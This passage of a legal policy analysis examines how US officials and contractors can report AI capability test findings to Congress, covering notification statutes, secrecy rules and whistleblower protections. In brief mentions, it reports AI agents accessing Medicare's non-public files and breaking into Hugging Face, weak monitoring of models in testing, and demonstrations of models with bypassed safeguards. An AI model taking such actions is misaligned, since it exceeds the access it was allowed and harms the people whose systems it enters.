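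The next section, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, places a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every department or agency "involved in intelligence activities". They must volunteer significant planned activities and significant intelligence failures, in writing, and explain why each one matters. They must also give either committee any material it requests about intelligence activities, if that material is in their custody or control. So a committee depends on officials to judge what is significant, unless it already knows enough to ask.

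Under section 3091(e), the Act may not be read as permission to withhold information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure of classified information. But section 3092 applies only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". These provisions are hard to reconcile, but I think the most natural reading is that an agency may control how and when it passes on its most sensitive material, but may not treat the committees as unauthorised to receive it. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence supports this reading, as it says that an agency that is unsure whether to notify the committees should notify them.

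Section 3091(d) also requires each intelligence committee to alert its own house, or another suitable committee, to any intelligence matter that needs attention. A warning about a model that can break into power companies could therefore reach the legislators who write the rules for those companies, if the intelligence committee recognised its importance.

### The Gang of Eight

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Covert actions have their own rules, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093. The President authorises one by signing a "finding", which is unrelated to a capability finding.

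The President normally reports the signed finding to both intelligence committees before a covert action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may instead tell only the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. This arrangement dates from a 1980 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

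Congress tightened the rules on restricted notice in 2010. The President must now give written reasons for limiting access, and within 180 days must either give every member of the two intelligence committees access or explain again why not. In the meantime, the President must tell the other members that a restricted notice exists and describe it in general terms.

Running a benchmark on a copied network is not a covert action, so these rules don't let an agency confine an ordinary test result to eight people. They would apply if the President approved using the model to secretly sabotage a foreign network. The signed finding must specify whether any third party outside the government and not under contract to it will participate significantly (Congressional Research Service, 2019), so it might have to mention the developer.

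Presidents have sometimes held very small briefings outside these rules. After September 2001 the Bush administration told only a handful of legislators about the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, which was hard to describe as covert action. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, complained in a handwritten letter to the Vice President in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult staff or counsel. A senator told that an AI model "broke in on most attempts" would be in much the same position without someone to explain how well the testers had defended the network.

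### Special access programmes

A special access programme is a classified programme with tighter limits on access than its classification level alone requires. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the Defense Department must report each year on its special access programmes to the armed services and appropriations committees. It may not start a programme until 30 days after it notifies those committees.

The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense leave information out of the reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give the omitted information, with a justification, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Officials call programmes with such omissions waived programmes. At most a dozen posts, including those on the defence appropriations subcommittees, carry the right to be briefed on these programmes, and one person may hold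 two posts. The waiver applies to the contents of reports, and the text does not extend it to the notice required before a programme starts.

Other legislators have even less access. A 2012 Air Force instruction, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, gave members of the defence committees access to all but the waived programmes. Other members needed the department's agreement. Members requesting records for themselves, rather than for a committee or constituent, got the same treatment as any other requester.

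Intelligence agencies call their equivalent a controlled access programme. *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires an agency to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees, and the party leaders of both houses, before it creates such a programme or a new compartment within one. The authorisation act of December 2024 also barred agencies from spending money before giving that notice, and required them to give notice before moving a capability out of a programme.

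| What the government is doing | Who must hear of it | When | Smallest group the law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | Currently, and in advance if it is significant | None specified, though "due regard" for secrecy applies |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Normally before it starts | The Gang of Eight |
| Controlled access programme | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and party leaders | Before creation, then at least twice a year | None specified |
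| Special access programme | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it starts, then yearly | Chair and senior minority member of each, for waived information |

Under these rules, the NSA must tell Congress that a new compartment exists if it moves its AI tests into one, but it owes no such notice if it keeps them at an ordinary classification level. Even if Congress hears about a testing programme, it may not hear the results. A report could accurately describe the programme's cost and milestones without mentioning that last month a model broke into nearly every system it was tested against.

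### The same result in two agencies

Suppose the tester's result belongs to the NSA. The agency is part of the intelligence community, so section 3092 clearly binds its director. It is less clear whether testing an American company's model is an "intelligence activity". The statute doesn't fully define the term, specifying only that it includes covert actions and financial intelligence. Executive Order 12333 defines it more broadly, as everything the order authorises intelligence agencies to do. The order gives the NSA a role in protecting national security systems as well as in spying. A government lawyer could argue that the NSA instead runs these tests under the June 2026 order, as commercial cybersecurity work.

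The lawyer's argument is weak if the agency means to use the model for collection, or if the result changes its view of what foreign hackers can do, because the finding then bears directly on intelligence work. Officials would still have to decide that the finding was significant, but it would be hard to justify any other conclusion about a model that defeats well-defended networks without human help. If a committee asked for the result, the agency would have little ground for refusing.

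Suppose CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has the same result. It is not on the statutory list of intelligence agencies, although the President could add it. The duty in section 3092 also covers departments "involved in intelligence activities", so it might apply to Commerce if CAISI were helping the NSA assess a foreign model. It probably doesn't apply to an ordinary test of an American model. No general statute requires the department to volunteer a capability finding to the committees that oversee it.

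Those committees can still ask for the information. The White House refused to release its testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's exemptions do not authorize withholding information from Congress. Trade secrecy does not automatically prevent disclosure to Congress either. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give a House subcommittee a company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves, because nothing suggested that the subcommittee would publish them.

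Even a minority of a committee's members can make a request with some legal force. 5 U.S.C. 2954 requires an agency to give any seven members of the House's main oversight committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, the information they request on matters within their committee's jurisdiction. Courts have not settled whether members can sue to enforce such a request. An appeals court let House members sue in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped the case.

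Congress's right to see a result may also depend on whether the Commerce Department has shared it with an intelligence agency. Section 3092 covers material in an intelligence agency's "custody or control", whoever produced it. If CAISI sends its result to the NSA and the NSA uses it in intelligence work, the intelligence committees can request it from the NSA.

### What the authorisation acts add

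Congress could remove this accident by requiring every government tester to report serious capability findings, but its recent laws mostly require reports on other subjects. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 created a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI, which must report to the defence committees by the end of January 2027. The report may well discuss what advanced models can do, but Congress can't rely on a single report with a fixed date to learn about a model due for release in sixteen days.

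In its February 2026 spending package, Congress also asked for reports on AI. According to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026), the Treasury has 270 days to tell the appropriations committees how much it uses AI in its sanctions, anti-money-laundering and intelligence work. The Treasury is also one of the three departments that set up testing under the June order, but the request doesn't cover what it learns from those tests. The request appears in an explanatory statement accompanying the law. Agencies usually follow such statements, though they generally aren't legally binding.

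The bills for fiscal year 2027 go somewhat further:

- The House defence bill would create a programme inside the Defense Department for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise in testing, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*.
- The House intelligence bill would put the NSA's AI Security Center into statute and widen the sharing of information about AI threats. It would also bar intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the committees, as ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) explains.
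- The Senate intelligence bill would expand oversight of how intelligence agencies use AI. The committee approved it by 14 votes to 3, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*.

A separate bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the Secretary of Defense set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That would help the department learn about models it already uses. Congress would learn something only if the department passed its reports on to the committees.

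None of these summaries mentions a duty to tell Congress what a government test has found. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence bill and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, were both still pending on December 1. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require disclosures about AI systems that help to build their successors. Incident reporting would not cover variant A, because no incident has occurred in that case.

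### Who controls a secret when the branches disagree

Presidents and Congress have never settled the constitutional dispute behind these statutes. Presidents claim that, as commander in chief, they control national security secrets whatever Congress enacts. They rely heavily on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board reviewing his dismissal could not second-guess the denial, and it said the President's authority over classified information comes primarily from the Constitution.

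But Egan was a labourer contesting the loss of his job, and the case did not involve withholding information from Congress. The Court also said that judges are reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which seems to accept that Congress can sometimes set different rules. *Egan* supports the President's power to decide which employees get clearances, but it gives much less support to keeping a committee from learning what a model can do.

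Executive privilege is the President's claim to keep some communications confidential. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognised the privilege but made President Nixon surrender his tapes for a criminal trial. The privilege covers advice to the President better than it covers facts, so a memorandum recommending how the President should respond to a benchmark score is much easier to protect than the score itself.

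Some observers hope that the informal reporting line from CAISSI's staff to the White House will bring the unit prominence and money, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It could also give government lawyers a new argument for withholding the unit's documents. Courts have extended the privilege to material that White House advisers solicit to advise the President, but have been less willing to protect documents that stay inside a department.

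Congress can't sensibly legislate on AI or fund cyber defences without knowing what the models can do. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that the power to compel information is an essential part of making law. Congress can also use its control of spending to get information, as it does by barring spending on controlled access programmes until it has been notified of them.

Congress can subpoena executive branch officials, but it has limited power to enforce those subpoenas. It can hold an official in contempt, but a criminal case needs a federal prosecutor, and the Justice Department has long refused to prosecute officials for withholding documents over which the President has claimed executive privilege. A civil suit to enforce the subpoena may still be unresolved when that Congress's term ends.

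Presidents also resist disclosure duties while Congress is writing them. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush objected to a bill that would have counted some requests to foreign governments as covert action, because even the possibility of a broad reading might have "a chilling effect" on diplomats. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the chairmen of both intelligence committees had already assured him in writing that they did not mean to cover preliminary contacts. He still refused to sign the bill. Congress revised it and in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, enacted the notice rules that remain the core of the law.

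A subpoena to a private company may get further than one to an agency. In the 1970s, a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for records of wiretaps that the FBI had requested without warrants. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. In *United States v. AT&T* (1977), the appeals court rejected both the executive's claim to absolute control of security information and the House's claim to absolute immunity from the courts. It told the two sides to negotiate over what the subcommittee's staff could inspect. Similarly, a committee that can't get the NSA's result on an AI model could ask the developer for its own result, which may not be classified.

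A member of Congress who learns a secret has a protection that the tester lacks, because the Constitution bars anyone from questioning members elsewhere for "any Speech or Debate" in Congress. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel called a night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government could not prosecute him for doing so. The protection did not cover his arrangement to have a private publisher print the papers, and either house can still punish or expel a member who reveals secrets. But the executive has no legal means of punishing a legislator who reads out a test result on the floor, which is one of its better reasons for caution about sharing results with legislators.

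### What Congress heard in 2026

In 2026 Congress learned a good deal about advanced models in private, much of it from the companies that make them. In April OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on their new cyber-capable models to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had held several such sessions with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff.

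Members of the same committee had just watched a demonstration of how someone might use models with bypassed safeguards to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that Congress was "light years behind".

In June, Anthropic privately showed its Mythos model to the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino. Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and take money out of accounts, and the model did so, then repaired the flaw. The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) relays this account from an interview in Punchbowl News. Garbarino called the model scary and said that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on".

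The demonstrations are poor substitutes for a test report, though they evidently made an impression. The company chose the task, set up the target and decided when to stop. A legislator watching the model work couldn't tell how often it fails, or whether the banking system resembled a real bank's. A company might want its model to look powerful, controllable, or more useful to defenders than to thieves, and one well-chosen demonstration could do all three without being dishonest. The government's testers have less reason to try to impress legislators, but legislators had no comparable right to hear from them.

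On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to senior officials about access to frontier models. The administration had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators asked for an unclassified account of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk.

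One of the five was Mark Warner, who as vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee is a member of the Gang of Eight and has about as much access to secrets as any legislator. His position evidently hadn't given him what he needed, since he still asked about the policy in a letter. He may already have known part of the answer and wanted a version he could discuss in public.

Two months later the testing framework was still secret, and two Democratic senators wrote again, this time to ask how much industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). No reply to either letter appears to have been published. Officials can legally ignore a letter, and in 2026 the Democrats had no committee chairs who could follow up with a subpoena.

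Members of both parties were dissatisfied. In September ten representatives, three of them Republicans, told House leaders that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which tested four public AI platforms at a senator's request, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

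Democrats won both houses in November, so they gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Refusing to disclose information will then have greater consequences for the administration, but that doesn't determine who should receive a capability finding. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community. A caucus has no subpoena power or statutory right to classified information, so its members would depend on what those contacts were willing and legally able to tell them.

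### Australia and the European Union

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it at least ten weeks later, on September 10, and Parliament held a hearing on October 6, less than four weeks after that. A duty on ministers to inform Parliament would not have shortened the first delay, because ministers did not yet know. Only an earlier warning from the company or better monitoring of the files could have shortened it.

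Australian legislators are no better placed than American legislators to learn secret information. The law that set up Parliament's intelligence committee bars it from reviewing particular operations, and ministers can resist other committees by claiming disclosure would harm the public interest. A classified result about what a model might do next would be harder to examine in an open hearing than the Medicare case was, because that case concerned something that had already happened to a public service.

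Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets, source code and material that bears on national security. They may request only what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings, and duties to provide information under national criminal law still apply.

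Article 78 gives no parliament a right to confidential findings. The European Parliament can question the Commission and set up a committee of inquiry, but it can't punish a witness who refuses to cooperate. Article 78 allows for exceptions in European trade secrets law, including one for people who reveal misconduct in the public interest. That exception would give little protection to an official in variant A, where there is no misconduct to reveal.

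### The duties in variant A

If the tester is working for the NSA, the agency's director should probably tell the intelligence committees about her result. The model's ability to break into well-defended networks affects both what the agency can do and what it must defend against, and the 2011 directive favours notice in doubtful cases. However, no statute sets a deadline in days. The duty to keep the committees "currently" informed is vague, which matters because the trusted partners get the model in sixteen days.

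If she works for CAISSI, the department probably has no duty to tell any committee unless one asks. Its leaders may still choose to brief cleared legislators. The June order does not forbid a briefing, though the framework's secret terms might discourage one.

In either case the duty isn't hers. She can ask her superiors in writing whether anyone has told the agency's congressional affairs office, and offer a short summary of the result that a legislator without an engineering degree could follow. The summary should include how the testers defended the network, how many attempts the model made, and how many failed. If her superiors decide not to tell Congress, that may be unwise, but in variant A it isn't necessarily unlawful.

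## Protected channels for the individual official or contractor

When an agency's leaders keep a capability finding from Congress, an employee who disagrees still has some lawful ways to report it. Her options depend on who employs her, whether the finding is classified, and whether anyone has done something wrong.

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. A statute can stop an employer from firing someone for a report without giving her permission to disclose secrets, so she could still be prosecuted for giving one to a person not authorized to receive it.

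### Federal employees outside the intelligence agencies

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened rules that Congress first passed in 1978. Under its central provision, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8), officials may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of a breach of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger clause matters most for AI because it applies even when nobody has broken a rule.

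The Act sets different conditions for different recipients:

- **The public.** She can tell anyone, including a reporter, if the information is unclassified and no statute specifically prohibits its disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation does not count as such a prohibition. The Trade Secrets Act is a statute, so publishing a developer's secrets would probably be unprotected.
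- **An inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel**, an independent agency that investigates reprisals. The Act protects these reports even if they contain classified information, though the person receiving them still needs the right clearance.
- **Congress.** The Act protects unclassified reports. It protects classified ones only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods.

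Under the Act's condition on classified reports to Congress, an official at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, could rely on the Act if her own department had classified the result, but not if the NSA had. The June 2026 order gives the NSA a leading part in the secret cyber benchmark, so she often won't be able to use the Act to take the most alarming results to a legislator.

"Substantial and specific" excludes general worry. According to the Senate report on the 1978 law, the law would protect a nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an environmental official who complains that his agency does too little.

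The leading court case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, whom the Interior Department fired after she told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers. In 2010 a federal appeals court focused on how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. Chambers got her job back the following year. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that courts have not required a catastrophe for a disclosure to be protected.

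An employee who simply thinks a model should not be released may have no protection, because the Act does not cover disagreement with lawful policy decisions unless she reasonably believes her disclosure reveals one of the wrongs or dangers it lists. She would do better to report that the model broke into a hardened network on most attempts.

If her agency retaliates, she can complain to the Office of Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases. She can appeal the Board's decision in court. The Act excludes employees of the NSA, the CIA and the other main intelligence agencies, so they cannot use this process. The FBI has separate rules.

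### The right to inform Congress

An older law, 5 U.S.C. 7211, seems to offer more. Under it, the right of federal employees to petition Congress, or to give information to either house, a committee or a member, "may not be interfered with or denied". Congress passed it in 1912 after Presidents Roosevelt and Taft ordered federal workers to approach Congress only through their department heads.

The section makes no exception for secrets, but the executive branch has long maintained that it doesn't entitle an employee to give classified information to a legislator without permission. The section also provides no remedy, so an employee whose agency punishes her has to find one in another statute.

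Richard Nuccio tested that position in 1995. Nuccio, a State Department official working on peace talks in Guatemala, came to believe that the government had misled Congress about the killings of Michael DeVine, an American innkeeper, and Efraín Bámaca Velásquez, a guerrilla leader married to an American lawyer. Intelligence reports linked both cases to a Guatemalan colonel who had been a paid CIA informant. Nuccio told Representative Robert Torricelli, a member of the House intelligence committee, and Torricelli made the matter public that March.

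After the disclosure, a presidential oversight board reported in 1996 that the CIA had failed to keep Congress properly informed, though it did not find that American officials had ordered the killings or known of them in advance. The agency's director dismissed two officers and disciplined others. In December 1996 he nevertheless stripped Nuccio of his access to sensitive intelligence, which made his job impossible, and Nuccio left the State Department early in 1997.

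Nuccio gave true information to Torricelli, a member of the committee that oversees the CIA, and people who think employees should be free to approach Congress cite this fact. Those who think agencies must control the process point out that Nuccio chose the recipient himself and that Torricelli then went to the press.

### The "urgent concern" procedure

In March 1998 the Senate voted 93 to 1 for a bill that would have told employees they could take evidence of wrongdoing, even classified evidence, straight to certain members of Congress. The Justice Department objected that it would let any employee override the President's control of secrets. Congress settled on a weaker version, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, whose main procedure is now in 5 U.S.C. 416. Contractors can use it too. It works as follows:

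1. The employee reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and if it does, sends it to the head of the agency.
3. The agency head has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, or doesn't pass it on accurately, the employee can approach the committees herself. She must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, that she means to do so, and then follow the head's directions on how to do it securely.

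An agency head who is the subject of the complaint is still part of the chain that handles it. A head who recognises a conflict of interest is supposed to return the complaint so that it can go to a more senior official, but the head decides whether there is a conflict. Courts cannot review what the head or the inspector general does.

An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It can also be a lie to Congress about a material fact concerning such an activity, the wilful withholding of such a fact from Congress, or a reprisal for reporting an urgent concern. Differences of opinion about public policy do not qualify.

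Lawyers can dispute every part of that definition. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern, because it didn't involve an intelligence activity under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The acting director held the complaint past the seven-day deadline, and the committees received it only in late September, after newspapers had reported its existence. Congress has since widened the definition to cover intelligence activities across the federal government, but a complaint must still concern an intelligence activity.

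After the NSA revoked Russell Tice's clearance and fired him in 2005, he tried to tell the House and Senate intelligence committees about what he considered probable illegal conduct by the agency. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Would-Be NSA Whistleblower Can’t Get Congress’ Attention*, the Senate committee's chairman never answered. House committee staff met him but concluded that neither they nor any member of the committee had the clearances to hear his complaint, which involved special access programmes.

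The NSA had told Tice much the same in a January 2006 letter. It affirmed his right to petition Congress, but told him to take his complaint to an inspector general first and to follow the Secretary of Defense's instructions on contacting the committees. The 1998 Act describes roughly that procedure, so the agency wasn't inventing an obstacle. A grand jury subpoenaed Tice in 2006 after he spoke to the press, but prosecutors never charged him. The committees could not examine a complaint about an agency they oversaw, which matters more here than whether his allegations were right.

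A classified complaint filed in May 2025 alleged misconduct by Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, and by another federal agency. The acting inspector general of the intelligence community decided that the allegations against Gabbard weren't credible and could not reach a decision about the agency. The complainant was then entitled to go to Congress directly, but first had to get directions from Gabbard, as director, on how to do so.

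The directions didn't come for eight months, according to a column by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group. The complaint stayed in a vault until newspapers reported on it, and the inspector general's office shared it with Congress only after that. Soon after the complaint arrived, Gabbard had placed an adviser in that office who reported directly to her. One of her former aides later replaced the acting inspector general.

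The column is openly hostile to Gabbard, and it doesn't establish that she ordered the delay. The allegations against her may have been baseless, as the acting inspector general thought. But the delay is worrying either way, because the 1998 Act set no deadline for the agency head's directions. If an inspector general rejects a complaint against the agency head, the agency head can delay it indefinitely by not giving those directions.

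### Contractors, and the limits of their protection

Congress extended protection to contractors' employees through a pilot programme in the defence authorisation act for 2013, and made it permanent in 2016. The rule for civilian agencies' contractors, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers reports of a substantial and specific danger, and of lawbreaking, waste and abuse connected with a federal contract. A similar statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers defence contractors. Both exclude reports by intelligence agencies' contractors about intelligence activities, or about anything they discovered while working for those agencies.

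A separate provision, 50 U.S.C. 3234 (*Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*), protects intelligence staff and contractors, whom Congress added in 2018. It also covers reports of dangers to public health or safety.

| Law | Whom it covers | Who may receive the report | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) | Most federal employees outside the intelligence agencies | Anyone, if the information is unclassified; inspectors general and the Special Counsel; Congress, with limits on secrets | The Merit Systems Protection Board and the courts |
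| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Contractors' employees, except on intelligence work | Members of Congress, inspectors general, government auditors, law enforcement, contract officials, courts, or the firm's own investigators | The agency head, after an inspector general's inquiry, and then the courts |
| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Intelligence agencies' employees and contractors, but not the FBI's | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, and the intelligence committees or their members | The President, through the agencies |
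| 5 U.S.C. 416 | Intelligence agencies' employees and contractors with an urgent concern | An inspector general, then the agency head, then the intelligence committees | No court |

Section 3234's protections are broad in some respects. A report doesn't lose protection because the employee made it aloud, as part of her normal duties, or to a supervisor who took part in the misconduct. A contractor may not punish an employee for a protected report even if an agency official asks it to, unless the official had authority to order the punishment and the order left the firm no choice.

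Enforcement is weak because the section leaves it to the President, and inspectors general can recommend a remedy but cannot impose one. The Project On Government Oversight told a House task force in 2025 that such employees must often seek protection from the agencies they accuse, and that an agency can punish an employee by reopening her security clearance. A cleared engineer who loses her clearance usually loses her job. Another statute forbids agencies from using clearance decisions in reprisal, but under *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts defer to the executive on clearances, so an employee has little chance of getting a court to restore one.

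POGO wants independent adjudicators, jury trials and a law overturning *Egan*. It also argues that weak official channels make leaks more likely, because people who can't get a hearing inside the government go to reporters. This is plausible and fits Tice's case, but one case can't show how common the pattern is.

In November 2026 President Trump directed contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information on their government work, and to cooperate with the White House in responding, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The instruction concerns requests made to companies. It can't cancel an individual employee's rights under sections 4712 and 3234, but a nervous employer could easily tell its staff that all contact with Congress now needs approval.

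### A danger that is nobody's fault

Variant A, where the model is dangerous and everyone has behaved properly, fits badly into these channels. If the tester works on a civilian contract for CAISSI, her result might well count as a substantial and specific danger, since she can name the model, the kind of network it breaks into, how often it succeeds and when outsiders will get it. But a judge might think the danger remote because she can't name anyone who intends to misuse the model.

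Section 3234, which protects NSA employees from reprisal, covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," but the urgent concern procedure doesn't use that phrase. A commercial model's skill at breaking into networks is not obviously a "deficiency" in an intelligence activity. An employee's objection to the model's release may also look like a difference of opinion about policy, which the procedure excludes.

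Section 3234 appears to protect an official or contractor who goes straight to a member of an intelligence committee, but it covers only a "lawful disclosure". The executive branch holds that she may take classified information to the committees only with permission or through the 1998 procedure, which accepts only urgent concerns. On this reading, she can safely tell an inspector general about the danger, but the inspector general decides whether to tell Congress.

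The words "public health or safety" leave another gap. A model that can read an embassy's cables may be just as serious for the government as one that can shut down hospitals, but it is harder to describe as a threat to public safety.

Some people want to change the test for protection. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a government programme to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She warns that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove in such a programme, because nobody can predict what form the harm will take or when it will come, and experts disagree about the size of the risk. She takes up an earlier proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely.

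Existing law already protects disclosures based on a reasonable belief that a danger exists. The proposal would instead require a reasonable belief about the effect of disclosing the danger. An engineer who thought there was a two per cent chance of disaster could then report the risk without showing that disaster was likely.

The Justice Department's objection to the Senate bill of 1998 applies with more force to this standard, since the department was unwilling to let individual employees decide who should receive secrets even when they had evidence of wrongdoing. The Senate report of 1978 aimed to exclude general alarm, and a test based on small probabilities of very large harms could let much of it back in. A judge would also find it hard to assess someone's prediction about her own disclosure, because telling a committee might lead to better defences or to a leak that helps thieves find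 the model. If many testers see the same result, the least cautious of them may disclose it even if the others would withhold it.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, reply that a finding of serious risk need not reveal how a company built its model, and that an employee can give any secret details to the authorities alone. They cite the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers. The reply is reasonable, but the Act protects only reports of a suspected violation of law, so it wouldn't help anyone in variant A.

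The looser standard seems defensible for reports to a cleared inspector general or committee, where a mistaken warning wastes a few hours of someone's time, but it would be reckless for disclosures to the public.

### The AI whistleblower bills cover company staff

The AI whistleblower protection bills cover people who work for AI companies, so they would not help the government's tester. Company employees do need protection, because most federal whistleblower protection for private employees covers only particular kinds of wrongdoing, and no federal law forbids building a dangerous model. In variant A, a Commerce official who reports an unclassified danger may have better protection than the developer's engineer who found it first.

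Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI backed down after the press took an interest.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with cosponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

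In late September Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the Act was still pending on November 5 and that it covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say the June amendment extended it to contractors. If neither version passes before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

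A broader House proposal, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that the proposal's sponsors released it in June as a discussion draft, and that it would override state rules on AI development for three years.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the largest AI developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety risks. It protects a report about danger only if the risk is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who sees a risk of twenty deaths would be better protected under the federal bill. SB 53 doesn't cover government testers, since they don't work for the developer.

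The need for such laws came up again in October 2026. On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman about three researchers OpenAI had fired: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

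According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the letter set a November 13 deadline for answers to 11 sets of questions and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. It also relayed a *New York Times* report that, months before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing.

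Those two employees had used an internal channel, and their executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Grassley's bill would protect such warnings from reprisal, but it couldn't make anyone act on them. Even if it were already law, it might not protect the three researchers, because it is aimed at reports made inside a company or to the government, and Redwood is outside both.

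### Britain's Official Secrets Act

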